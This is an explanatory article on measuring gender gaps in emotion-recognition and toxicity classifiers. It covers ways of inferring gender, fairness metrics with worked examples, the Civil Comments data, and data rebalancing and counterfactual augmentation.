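# Gender gaps in emotion recognition and toxicity detection from text

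## What emotion and toxicity classifiers do, and where gender enters

Emotion recognition and toxicity detection are tasks in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. An emotion recognition program labels a text with an emotion, such as sadness or anger, or rates the emotion's strength. A toxicity detection program scores a text for rude, abusive or hateful content. Both are classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. Websites use them to screen comments, and social scientists use them to track public mood. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, names public health and commerce among the fields that could benefit from emotion recognition, and the suppression of dissidents among its possible harms.

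Classifiers make mistakes that often differ by gender. This may be the gender of the person who wrote the text, the person it mentions, or the people who labeled the examples the classifier learned from. The differences do not always disadvantage the same gender.

### The two tasks

Most readers would call the message "The flat is so quiet since he left" sad, though no word in it names a feeling. An emotion classifier should label it "sadness". Sentiment analysis, the coarsest form of emotion recognition, only sorts texts into positive, negative and neutral, so it should label this message "negative".

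Other schemes are much finer. GoEmotions, a collection of English Reddit comments, has labels for 27 emotions plus neutral (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026, *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*). The choice of scheme determines what counts as a mistake. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) groups 16 mood tags from a social media platform into five emotions, and then groups those into positive and negative. A program that mistakes an angry post for a frightened one is wrong only on the five-emotion scale, since both emotions are negative.

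Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, provides the usual definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. An example is "Nobody asked you, idiot, so log off." Hate speech is a narrower category. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for attacks on people over protected characteristics such as religion or gender, so an insult about someone's cooking can be toxic without being hate speech. Many studies do not clearly distinguish the two, and a classifier built for one may do badly on the other.

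Jigsaw also built the best-known toxicity classifier, Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks a threshold, say 0.7, above which a text counts as toxic. Much published research depends on its scores. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026.

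### Three kinds of system

The oldest method is a word list that links words to emotions, such as "grief" to sadness and "delight" to joy. A program then counts the listed words in a text. VADER, a popular tool of this type, gives each text a single score. Smirnov and colleagues counted scores of 0.05 and above as positive, scores of -0.05 and below as negative, and the rest as neutral. Word lists are easy to run and inspect, but, as *Politics of Feelings* (2026) notes, they often take no account of context. For example, a simple list that marks "killed" as negative will wrongly score "You killed it on stage tonight" as negative.

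A trained classifier learns from examples instead. Researchers collect texts, annotators (people who label texts for training or testing) mark each one as angry, toxic or whatever the task requires, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. Most recent classifiers are transformers, neural networks that represent each word using the words around it, which solves much of the "killed it" problem. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that harmful posts make up no more than about 3% of tweets, so a random sample contains very few. Researchers therefore search for keywords and topics that tend to attract abuse, and the classifier can learn to treat those words as toxic in themselves.

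The third kind of system is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to handle language in general. The user writes an instruction, called a prompt, and needs no labelled examples. Smirnov and colleagues prompted the model in their study to label text as negative, neutral or positive. For toxicity, specialised "guard" models such as Llama Guard accept a written policy as part of the prompt. Whoever writes that policy decides what counts as toxic, whereas Jigsaw used to decide this for everybody.

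### Right and wrong answers

A classifier that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose a website receives 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, and its classifier flags 120. If 80 of the flagged comments are toxic, those 80 are true positives. The other 40 are false positives, harmless comments that the classifier flagged. The 20 toxic comments it missed are false negatives. The remaining 860 comments, which are harmless and unflagged, are true negatives.

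The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments the classifier catches, in this example 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments it wrongly flags, here 40 out of 900, or about 4.4%. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives. Jigsaw's early tests produced a false positive when the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity.

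False positives and false negatives are counted the same way for emotions, one emotion at a time. If a classifier labels a sad post "neutral", that is a false negative for sadness. If it labels the post "happy", that is both a false negative for sadness and a false positive for happiness.

All of this assumes that each text has a correct label, which usually comes from an annotator reading a stranger's words. Less often, the writer supplies the label, which is then called a self-label. For example, Smirnov and colleagues studied posts from TalkLife, where people share how they feel and tag each post with their own mood. Annotators and writers can easily disagree. Someone might write "Busy week, whatever" and tag it "lonely", while an outside reader would see only a busy week.

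### Author, person mentioned, annotator

Gender can enter emotion labeling through the author of a text, the person it mentions, and the annotators who label it, and each raises a separate question. For example, a woman might write, "My brother forgot my birthday again," and a female annotator might label the sentence "sad" while a male annotator labels it "annoyed".

An author gap is a difference in a classifier's error rates between texts written by women and texts written by men. Finding one requires many texts by women and by men, each labeled with the correct classification. The words "my brother" in a text don't show the author's gender, since a woman or a man could have written them.

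A mention gap is a difference in a classifier's scores or errors between texts about women and texts about men. One way to test for it is to change "brother" to "sister" in a text and run the classifier again. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with image captions, changing the gender of the person described and checking whether the models' answers stayed the same.

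An annotator gap is a difference in how well a classifier reproduces the judgements of women and of men who label text. If the classifier returns "annoyed" for the birthday sentence, its output matches the man's label. One sentence isn't enough to establish a gap, but a pattern may appear over thousands of sentences if the researchers kept each annotator's label instead of merging them into a majority vote.

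A classifier can have one of these gaps without the others. If it gives the same answer for "brother" and "sister" every time, it has no mention gap on that test, but it may still miss sadness more often in men's posts than in women's if the men use phrases it never learned. An annotator gap is possible even when every author in the collection is a woman.

Part of this distinction comes from *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020), which separates the gender of the person spoken about (ABOUT), the speaker (AS) and the addressee (TO). In its example, "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", the speaker is a woman and the addressee a man. AS corresponds to the author and ABOUT to the person mentioned. The scheme doesn't include annotators because they aren't part of the conversation.

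Dinan and colleagues also trained classifiers to guess gender along each dimension. The classifier trained on speakers was right 78% of the time on speakers but only 47% of the time on people mentioned. The classifier trained on people mentioned carried over better, scoring 70% on its own task and 68% on speakers. The test sentences were artificial, because crowdworkers had rewritten them to make the gender obvious. Even so, the first result is a good reason not to assume that a finding about one dimension applies to another.

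### How researchers learn anyone's gender

Few texts are labelled with their author's gender. Many platforms do not ask for it, and people can decline to answer or answer falsely. The best source is the author, and *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) endorses self-identification as the standard wherever researchers can get it. TalkLife lets its users choose female, male or non-binary, or write in something else, which gave Smirnov and colleagues about 1.7 million usable posts. Of 50 papers from 2020 and 2021 that Devinney and colleagues examined, one relied on authors' self-identification.

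The common substitute is the first name. A typical tool looks up how many women and men have the name in some reference population and assigns the majority gender. If 77% of people called Leslie are women, it labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%. The majority can also differ by country. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) notes that Andrea is a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany.

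Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, checked guesses of gender from names against the self-reports of 19,924 social science authors. The most popular tool was wrong for 4.6% of them overall, but 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It misgendered 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It was wrong about every non-binary person because it has no such category.

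Language models have not solved this problem. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested several tools on 10,000 Chinese given names in Roman letters, a sample deliberately heavy in ambiguous names. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Unknown" for 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 72%. On the names they labelled, the two models matched the majority gender 85% and 88% of the time, compared with 70% for the conventional tool Genderize.io on the names it labelled. Much of Haiku's advantage came from skipping hard cases, since it and Genderize.io did equally well on the names both labelled. "Unknown" is arguably the right answer for an ambiguous name, but dropping people with such names changes the population being studied.

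Wrong guesses about gender also distort the gap researchers are trying to measure. Suppose a classifier errs on 20% of women's texts and 30% of men's, the two groups are the same size, and a tool that infers gender from names mislabels 10% of each group. The group labeled women is then 90% women and 10% men, so its measured error rate is 21%. The rate for the group labeled men is 29%, so the measured gap is eight points instead of ten. The distortion is harder to predict when the tool's mistakes are uneven or when it leaves people out. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that nobody should take name-based results seriously unless they have been checked against self-reported data.

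Some researchers guess a writer's gender from the profile photograph, but many people do not use a picture of their own face, and commercial face software is least accurate for dark-skinned women. Others use a program to predict gender. Dinan and colleagues labelled Yelp restaurant reviewers with an existing predictor and kept only the reviews with very high-confidence predictions. If such a program works from the writing itself, this filtering will tend to keep women whose writing matches the program's pattern for women, which is a problem for studies of whether women and men write differently.

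For mention gaps, the text itself usually indicates gender, through pronouns and words like "brother". *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard method of comparing "He went to the park" with "She went to the park". English pronouns are fairly reliable for this, but other word pairs are less so because they can differ in more than gender. "Spinster", for example, is an insult in a way that "bachelor" is not.

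Annotators are the easiest people to ask about themselves, but their answers often go unpublished. Jigsaw never documented who labelled Perspective's training data. Hartmann and colleagues observe that outsiders can therefore measure the system's disparities but cannot trace them to the annotators.

Nearly all of this work recognises only women and men. Devinney and colleagues found a two-gender model in 118 of the 126 papers in their first sample and in 41 of the 50 in their second. Some of the reasons are practical. Smirnov and colleagues had too few posts from non-binary users for statistical analysis. Tools that infer gender from names return only two categories, tests that swap gendered words rely on pairs, and researchers who want to compare their results with older datasets have to use the older categories. Devinney and colleagues do not accept comparability as a justification, and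 they regard a binary adopted for convenience as a rejection of non-binary people. Very little is known about how these classifiers treat anyone who is neither a woman nor a man.

### Four accounts of the cause

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the gaps. First, texts by or about one gender may be scarce in the training data, or appear too often with a particular label, and the classifier learns the imbalance. Second, the labels may depend on who the annotators are, because their readings of a text are treated as correct. Third, women and men may express feelings differently in writing, and some of those expressions may be harder to detect. Fourth, language models may learn stereotypes from their training text, such as the angry man and the sad woman, and apply them when they label new text.

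## How a gender gap is measured

Testing these explanations requires measuring the gap, and there are many ways to do so. Two studies of the same classifier can disagree about the size of its gender gap, or even about which gender it disadvantages, because they used different formulas. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 26 measures of how a system's performance differs between groups. Most of these measures are variations on a few basic ideas, and an invented example shows how those ideas can give different results.

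### A worked example

Suppose a toxicity classifier screens 1,000 comments about women, 300 of them toxic, and 1,000 comments about men, 100 of them toxic. For both groups it has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1.

| | Comments about women | Comments about men |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 300 | 100 |
| Toxic and flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Harmless but flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Share of all comments flagged | 31% | 17% |
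| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 47% |

The classifier makes errors at the same rates for both groups, yet it flags comments about women almost twice as often. Its flags are also much less reliable for men, since more than half of the flagged comments about men are harmless.

The last row of the table is the classifier's precision. If p is the share of comments that are toxic, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

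precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

T and F are the same for women and men here, so the whole difference in precision comes from p. Adjusting the classifier to equalise precision would make its error rates unequal, unless it stopped making false positives altogether. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, cite a general theorem that a classifier cannot equalise several of the common measures at once when the groups differ in how often the label applies. Anyone who reports a gap therefore has to choose which measure should be equal.

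### Gaps in error rates

The simplest choice is the true positive rate:

true positive rate gap = TPR(women) − TPR(men)

In the example, the gap is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany, 2023) takes the absolute value of this difference, which removes its direction. Chen and colleagues keep the sign, so a positive number means the classifier is right more often for women. The sign is worth keeping because some gaps in this field disadvantage women and others disadvantage men.

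The true positive rate gap leaves out false positives. Suppose the classifier's false positive rate for comments about women rises to 0.2. It now wrongly flags 140 harmless comments about women instead of 70, and its precision for women drops from 77% to 63%, but the gap is still zero.

The measure also depends only on the toxic comments, which are usually few. The example has 100 toxic comments about men, and a classifier that catches 80 of them could easily have caught 75 or 85 in another sample, so a gap of five points could well be due to chance.

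Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, proposed a pair of measures that cover both kinds of error. The first is

false positive equality difference = sum over all groups g of |FPR − FPR(g)|

where FPR is the false positive rate for the whole test set and FPR(g) the rate for one group. In the altered example the classifier wrongly flags 230 of 1,600 harmless comments, an overall rate of about 0.144. The rate for women is 0.056 above that and the rate for men 0.044 below it, so the equality difference is 0.10. The false negative equality difference uses the same formula with false negative rates. Here it is zero, because the classifier still misses 20% of the toxic comments in each group.

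The equality difference also does not show which gender has the higher error rate. If the classifier had a false positive rate of 0.2 for men and 0.1 for women, the result would again be 0.10. The result also depends on what else is in the test set. If the test set gained 8,000 harmless comments that mention nobody, and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them, the overall rate would drop to about 0.066. The distances for women and men would then add up to 0.17, although the classifier's error rates for both groups would be unchanged. Because the equality difference is a sum, it also tends to grow with the number of groups. Dixon and colleagues applied it to some 50 identity terms at once, so their totals are not comparable with a total for two genders. Czarnowska and colleagues point out that any such single figure does not show which group is responsible. With only two groups, it is easy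 to report both rates.

Another approach is to compare how often the classifier gives the label to each group, regardless of errors. Demographic parity requires the two shares to be equal. In the original example, the gap is 31% − 17%, or 14 percentage points. A perfect classifier would have a larger gap, 20 points, because it would flag 30% of the comments about women and 10% of those about men. Forcing the shares to be equal can also do harm. To lower the share for women to 17%, the classifier would have to drop 140 of its 310 flags. Only 70 of the 310 are mistakes, so it would let through at least 70 more toxic comments.

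An advantage of label frequencies is that researchers can compute them without knowing the correct labels. They are informative if a researcher has made sure that the toxic share is the same for both genders. Otherwise they mix the classifier's behaviour with real differences between the texts. For example, if an emotion classifier labels more posts by women than by men as "sad", the difference could come from the writers or from the classifier.

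All of these formulas also work for author gaps, with "comments by women" in place of "comments about women", and for emotions, one emotion at a time. A classifier with five emotion labels has five true positive rate gaps, and a plain average of them can mislead. If the true positive rate for anger is ten points higher for women's posts, the rate for sadness is ten points higher for men's, and the other three rates are equal, the average gap is zero. In a test with 28 occupations instead of emotions, Chen and colleagues avoid this by squaring the gaps, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Their method would give about six points here.

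### Measures that need no threshold

Error rates can be calculated only after someone picks a threshold. Dixon and colleagues used the score at which a classifier's false positive and false negative rates are equal on a general test set. A website with a different threshold might have a different gap, and some sites sort comments by score without using a threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced five measures that use the scores directly. The team worked at Jigsaw and tested the measures on Perspective.

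Three of the five use a standard statistic called AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment, three are in the right order and one (0.6 against 0.7) is not, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

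Computing an AUC separately for each gender can miss a gap between them. If every harmless comment about men scores 0.3 and every toxic one 0.6, while comments about women score 0.65 and 0.95, the AUC is a perfect 1 within each group. But no single threshold separates harmless from toxic comments for both groups. At 0.5 the classifier flags every harmless comment about women, and at 0.8 it misses every toxic comment about men.

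Borkan and colleagues solve this by mixing the groups. They call the comments that mention a given identity the subgroup and all other comments the background, and compute three AUCs:

| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier separates toxic from harmless poorly within the group |
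| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | Harmless comments about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Toxic comments about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

In the invented case, with comments about men as the background, the BPSN AUC for women is 0 because every harmless comment about a woman (0.65) scores higher than every toxic comment about a man (0.6). The BNSP AUC is 1. Together, these values show that the classifier's problem with comments about women is false positives.

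These AUCs depend only on how the scores rank the comments. Suppose harmless comments about women scored 0.5 and toxic ones 0.8 instead. A threshold of 0.55 would separate toxic from harmless comments perfectly in both groups, and all three AUCs would be 1. But a site that had tuned its threshold on comments about men might well have chosen 0.45, which would flag every harmless comment about women.

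The other two measures, the average equality gaps, are meant for such shifts. The positive one compares toxic comments with toxic comments:

positive average equality gap = ½ − P(a toxic background comment outscores a toxic subgroup comment)

The positive average equality gap is 0 when neither side's toxic comments tend to score higher, 0.5 when the subgroup's always do and −0.5 when the background's always do. In the case just described it is 0.5. The negative average equality gap does the same for harmless comments. Borkan and colleagues show with simulated scores that none of the five measures shows much of a gap when one group's scores are more spread out but have the same average, and the scores of toxic and harmless comments do not overlap.

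The background for women is usually all other comments, including those that mention nobody. A low BPSN AUC for women may therefore only mean that naming any gender raises the score. Finding a gender gap requires computing each measure for women and for men and comparing the results.

This comparison found very little gender gap in Perspective. Borkan and colleagues tested a later version of it on artificial sentences that each contained one of 50 identity terms. The three AUCs were 1.0, 1.0 and 0.99 for both "male" and "female", so neither word caused many mistakes. The negative average equality gap did differ, at −0.25 for "male" and −0.13 for "female". This means a harmless sentence with a different identity term scored higher than one with "male" about 75% of the time, and higher than one with "female" about 63% of the time.

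### The Civil Comments data

Artificial sentences are easy to classify, so Borkan and colleagues also built a large test set of real comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plug-in for independent news sites. The company behind Civil Comments released the comments as a public archive when it shut down in 2017. According to the dataset's page at TensorFlow, a machine learning software library, they date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language sites.

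Jigsaw asked crowdworkers to rate about 1.8 million of these comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) reports that ten people saw each comment, and more than 100 saw some. The toxicity score is the share of annotators who chose one of the first two answers, and researchers usually treat a comment as toxic if it scores at least 0.5. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) gives two examples that mention women. "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" scored 0. A comment that used a slur for a woman and asked who would read a book by a woman scored 0.83.

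For about 450,000 comments, annotators also answered the question "What genders are referenced in the comment?" They could choose male, female, transgender or other, and they answered similar questions about religion, race, sexual orientation and disability. Human annotators can tag comments that a word list would miss because they contain no obvious keyword. Jigsaw selected some of the comments with a model that detected mentions of identity, so the tagged set is not a random sample of what readers wrote.

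Borkan and colleagues count 53,429 comments that mention women, of which 13.7% are toxic, and 44,484 that mention men, of which 15.0% are toxic. Of all comments, 8.0% are toxic. The difference between the genders is far smaller than in the worked example and in the opposite direction. A classifier that flags 80% of toxic comments and 10% of non-toxic ones, as in the worked example, would flag about 20% of the comments that mention women and 21% of those that mention men, with a precision of 56% and 59%. Unequal toxic shares can therefore explain only a small gap in flagging or precision on this dataset.

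Annotators tagged only which genders a comment referred to, so a tag doesn't show that the comment was aimed at that gender. For example, "My sister voted for this idiot of a mayor" is toxic and mentions a woman, but the insult is for the mayor. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which uses the same data to compare how common toxicity is across groups, makes this point explicitly. *Same Same, But Different* (2023) treats the tagged gender as the comment's target.

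Many comments mention both women and men. In the training data for *Same Same, But Different*, 22,149 posts are about women only, 15,305 about men only and 11,134 about both, so nearly a quarter belong to both groups. Researchers deal with these in different ways:

- *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* drops them.
- Chen and colleagues assign each comment to the gender that more annotators chose, and discard it if the two shares differ by 0.5 or less.
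- *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, leaves the groups overlapping. It judges a classifier by its lowest true positive or true negative rate over eight identities, among them male and female.

The last method, which scores a classifier only on the group it handles worst, does not measure a gender gap. If a classifier does worst on comments about Muslims, its score is the same whether or not it treats women and men alike.

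Combined scores have the same drawback. Duchêne and colleagues trained 16 classifiers on Civil Comments and averaged each AUC over the identities. The BNSP AUC was above 0.94 for every classifier, while the BPSN AUC was mostly between 0.79 and 0.90. False positives on comments that mention an identity are evidently the bigger problem. But the classifiers performed worst on comments about Black, white, gay and Muslim people, so the averages are weak evidence about gender.

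Reichert and colleagues' results show how a difference in the share of comments that are toxic can look like a difference in error rates. They reported that their best classifier on the original data had a false negative rate of 0.08 for comments that mention an identity and 0.03 for the rest, with false positive rates of 0.03 and 0.01, and concluded that it was biased. However, they also reported an AUC of 0.76, and a classifier with error rates that low would have an AUC of at least 0.89. Most likely, they divided each group's errors by all its comments, instead of dividing false negatives by the toxic comments and false positives by the harmless ones. In the worked example, this would turn equal false negative rates of 20% into 6% for comments about women (60 missed out of 1,000) and 2% for comments about men (20 out of 1,000), only because more of the comments about women are toxic.

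Jigsaw's data has two further limits. Annotators rated each comment without seeing the one it replied to, so "Typical of her" might get a low score whatever it was answering. The archive also has no user IDs, so nobody can tell whether a woman or a man wrote a given comment, and author gaps can't be studied.

### What each kind of test material can reveal

Template test sets are the easiest alternative to real comments. A researcher writes a sentence with a slot, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and fills the slot with different identity terms. Dixon and colleagues made 77,000 sentences this way, half of them toxic, to test a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. The best-known example for sentiment and emotion intensity is the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Because every group gets the same sentences, the toxic share is equal by design and any difference in scores comes from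 the inserted word. Templates can also cover more than two genders. Sobhani and colleagues wrote 1,002 test sentences each for women, men and gender-neutral wording, and found that hate speech classifiers treated the neutral sentences more like those about men. However, this result is about words such as "they" and may not apply to how people write about someone who is non-binary.

Template sentences are unlike what people usually write. Borkan and colleagues found lower AUCs and more variation between groups on real comments than on templates. Templates can also exaggerate an improvement. Between two versions of Perspective, the BPSN AUC for template sentences containing the word "homosexual" rose from 0.43 to 0.91, but the two versions performed much the same on the full set of real comments. Jigsaw had concentrated its fix on short comments, and template sentences are short.

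Swapping the gendered words in real sentences keeps more of the natural language. Chen and colleagues replace "he" with "she", "Mr" with "Ms" and so on. The swaps have to take grammar into account, since "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" and "his" in "I saw her car". Some results are nonsense, such as "He is pregnant with twins". In other sentences, the swap may change the correct label. An insult that relies on a stereotype about women may only be puzzling when aimed at a man, so a classifier is arguably right to give that version a lower score. Sobhani and colleagues rewrote part of their training data in gender-neutral language and acknowledge that they did not check whether the labels still fitted.

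Templates and swaps can reveal only mention gaps. Replacing "my wife" with "my husband" in a man's post changes who the post is about, and perhaps what a reader assumes about the writer, but it does not produce the post a woman would have written. Studies of author gaps therefore use real posts, such as those from TalkLife.

The usual release of Civil Comments can't be used to measure gaps between annotators, because it gives only the share of annotators who found a comment toxic. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists a more suitable set of 100,000 Wikipedia comments. Each comment has ten separate judgements on whether it is a personal attack, from a pool of about 4,000 annotators.

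| Test material | Gap it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | Mention gap caused by particular words | Simple and unnatural |
| Real sentences with gendered words swapped | Mention gap caused by particular words | Some swaps make no sense or change the correct label |
| Real comments tagged for gender mentioned | Mention gap from any cause | Comments about women and men also differ in topic and tone |
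| Texts by authors of known gender | Author gap | Few platforms record gender |
| Individual labels from annotators of known gender | Annotator gap | Datasets often publish only the combined label |

### Statistical and causal fairness

Tests on real texts and tests on altered texts measure two different kinds of fairness. A classifier is statistically fair if its error rates are equal across groups of real texts. It is causally fair if its output for a text stays the same when only the gendered words change. Other researchers, including Czarnowska and colleagues, call these group fairness and counterfactual fairness.

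Chen and colleagues write the causal gap for a single text x as

|f(x | do(G = female)) − f(x | do(G = male))|

where f is the classifier's output and "do" means that the researcher sets the gender G by editing the text, instead of taking it as found. Averaged over many texts, this shows how much the gendered words matter.

A classifier can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose gendered words don't affect a classifier's output, but it wrongly flags every harmless comment containing "drama". The word occurs in 140 of the 700 harmless comments about women and in 90 of the 900 about men. The classifier is causally fair because changing a comment's gendered words doesn't change the result. For example, it flags "She loved the drama at the Playhouse" and also flags the same sentence with "He". But it is not statistically fair, because its false positive rates are 0.2 for women and 0.1 for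 men, as in the altered worked example.

Suppose a classifier flags harmless comments only if they combine "she" with "angry" or "he" with "drunk". If the first combination occurs in 70 of the 700 harmless comments about women and the second in 90 of the 900 about men, the false positive rate is 0.1 for both. The classifier is statistically fair if it also catches toxic comments equally often for both genders. But it flags "She was angry about the parking" and not the same sentence with "he". Without the absolute value in the formula, the comments where "she" raises the score and those where "he" does could cancel out in the average, and the classifier would look causally fair as well. The absolute value also hides which gender is worse off, so Chen and colleagues leave it out when they want to know the direction.

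They also produced the first kind of failure deliberately, using a program that guesses people's occupations from their online biographies by adding up a weight for each word. When they set the weights of all gendered words to zero, the causal gap in true positive rates disappeared for every occupation. The statistical gap remained for most occupations because other words in the biographies still differed between women and men. With ordinary classifiers, the two gaps sometimes had opposite signs for the same occupation.

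Supporters of causal measures argue that a statistical gap cannot show whether gender causes the errors, since comments about women and men differ in many other ways. This matters if the aim is to find out what the classifier responds to. It makes little difference to someone whose harmless comment was removed from a website whether the word "she" or the word "drama" was responsible, and the statistical measure counts the error either way. A causal test also depends on the quality of its list of gendered words. No such list exists for author gaps, because a writer's gender may show in topic, tone or phrasing, or not at all, so in practice researchers measure those gaps statistically.

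## The view that skewed training data causes the gap and rebalancing cures it

The simplest explanation of the gaps is that classifiers learn them from skewed training data. If "woman" appears mostly in abusive training texts, a classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of abuse and then flags harmless sentences about women. The proposed remedy, called rebalancing, is to change the training data until gender no longer predicts the label. Almost all of the evidence concerns mention gaps, since gendered words are easy to count, add and swap.

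### How a word becomes a sign of abuse

*Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) starts from a classifier that labelled the sentence "You are a good woman" as sexist. The classifier was trained on an existing set of about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist. The set's creators searched Twitter for terms common in sexist posts, such as "feminazi". A search like that finds many attacks on women and few ordinary remarks about them.

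Suppose 330 of 1,000 training tweets are sexist. The word "woman" occurs in 100 tweets, 80 of them sexist, and "good" occurs in 100, 33 of them sexist. A simple classifier scores a tweet by adding up the weights of its words. During training, it raises the weights of words in sexist tweets it scored too low and lowers the weights of words in harmless tweets it scored too high. The weight of "woman" goes up far more often than down. "Good" is no more common in sexist tweets than in harmless ones, so its weight stays near zero, as do the weights of "you", "are" and "a". The score of "You are a good woman" therefore comes almost entirely from "woman".

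Neural networks can use the words around "woman", but they only learn to if ignoring the context causes mistakes in training. In the invented example, only 20 harmless tweets contain the word, so a classifier that flags every tweet containing it makes just 20 mistakes in 1,000. Dixon and colleagues give this as the reason their networks overgeneralised. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem, because the test tweets usually come from the same collection and have the same skew.

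The comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that Dixon and colleagues used had a similar skew for some words. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Other words had no skew. "Feminist", for example, appeared in 0.05% of both the toxic comments and all comments.

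### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues corrected the skew by adding enough non-toxic examples of each of the worst affected terms to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the dataset average. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their classifier was sensitive to length. The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic. They checked 1,000 samples and found that 99.5% were non-toxic. They added 4,620 texts to 127,820 comments, an increase of less than 4%.

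They then trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of text classifier before transformers, on the original data and on the corrected data. As a control, they also trained it on the original data plus 4,620 randomly chosen texts from Wikipedia articles. They repeated each training run ten times.

| Training data | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC on real comments | AUC on template sentences |
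|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With random Wikipedia text | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| With harmless text containing identity terms | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The equality differences are sums over 50 identity terms. Fifty differences between error rates, each at most 1, can't add up to 74, so the totals presumably cover all ten runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of 15 percentage points before the correction and 11 points after it. The correction helped, but most of the variation remained.

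The control is the most persuasive part of the experiment. Adding random Wikipedia text did not help, so the improvement came from the identity terms, not the extra data. Results from Perspective, which Jigsaw corrected in the same way, support this conclusion. Borkan and colleagues found that the original version had treated identity groups most unevenly in short comments, where the training data had been most skewed. They also found no improvement for groups, such as Black and Asian people, for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text.

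The two versions of Perspective performed much the same on the full set of real comments. In *Conversation—AI*, Vasserman, one of Dixon's co-authors, calls the results on real data "mixed".

The correction also seems to have done little to reduce the difference between women and men. Most of the terms in Dixon's totals are unrelated to gender. The negative average equality gaps for "male" and "female" were roughly 0.1 apart in the original version of Perspective (−0.11 and −0.015) and remained so in the corrected version.

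Rebalancing can even increase errors. Reichert and colleagues trained a classifier on equal numbers of four kinds of comment: toxic and harmless ones that mention an identity, and toxic and harmless ones that do not. The reported false positive rate rose from 0.03 to 0.11 for comments that mention an identity and from 0.01 to 0.06 for the rest. The gap between the two rates grew from two percentage points to five, but Reichert and colleagues count the result as a reduction in bias because the ratio fell from three to less than two. Both rates probably rose because half of the new training set was toxic, compared with 8% of the original data, which made the classifier flag more comments of every kind. Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem by adding only harmless text.

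### Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation needs no outside text. It works as follows:

1. Make a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "brother" and "sister".
2. Copy each training text and swap every listed word in the copy. "My sister hates her boss" becomes "My brother hates his boss".
3. Give the copy the same label as the original.
4. Train the classifier on the originals and the copies together.

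In the invented example, "woman" occurs in 100 tweets, 80 of them sexist. Suppose "man" occurs in 50 others, 10 of them sexist. After augmentation, each word occurs in 150 tweets, 90 of them sexist. The classifier can no longer improve its answers by treating the two words differently.

However, 60% of the examples containing each word are now sexist, compared with 33% of the whole dataset. The share has fallen from 80% for "woman" but risen from 20% for "man". A classifier trained on this data could well flag both "You are a good man" and "You are a good woman". Augmentation gives the two genders equal shares but leaves gendered words associated with sexism, whereas Dixon's method tries to bring every word's share down to the average.

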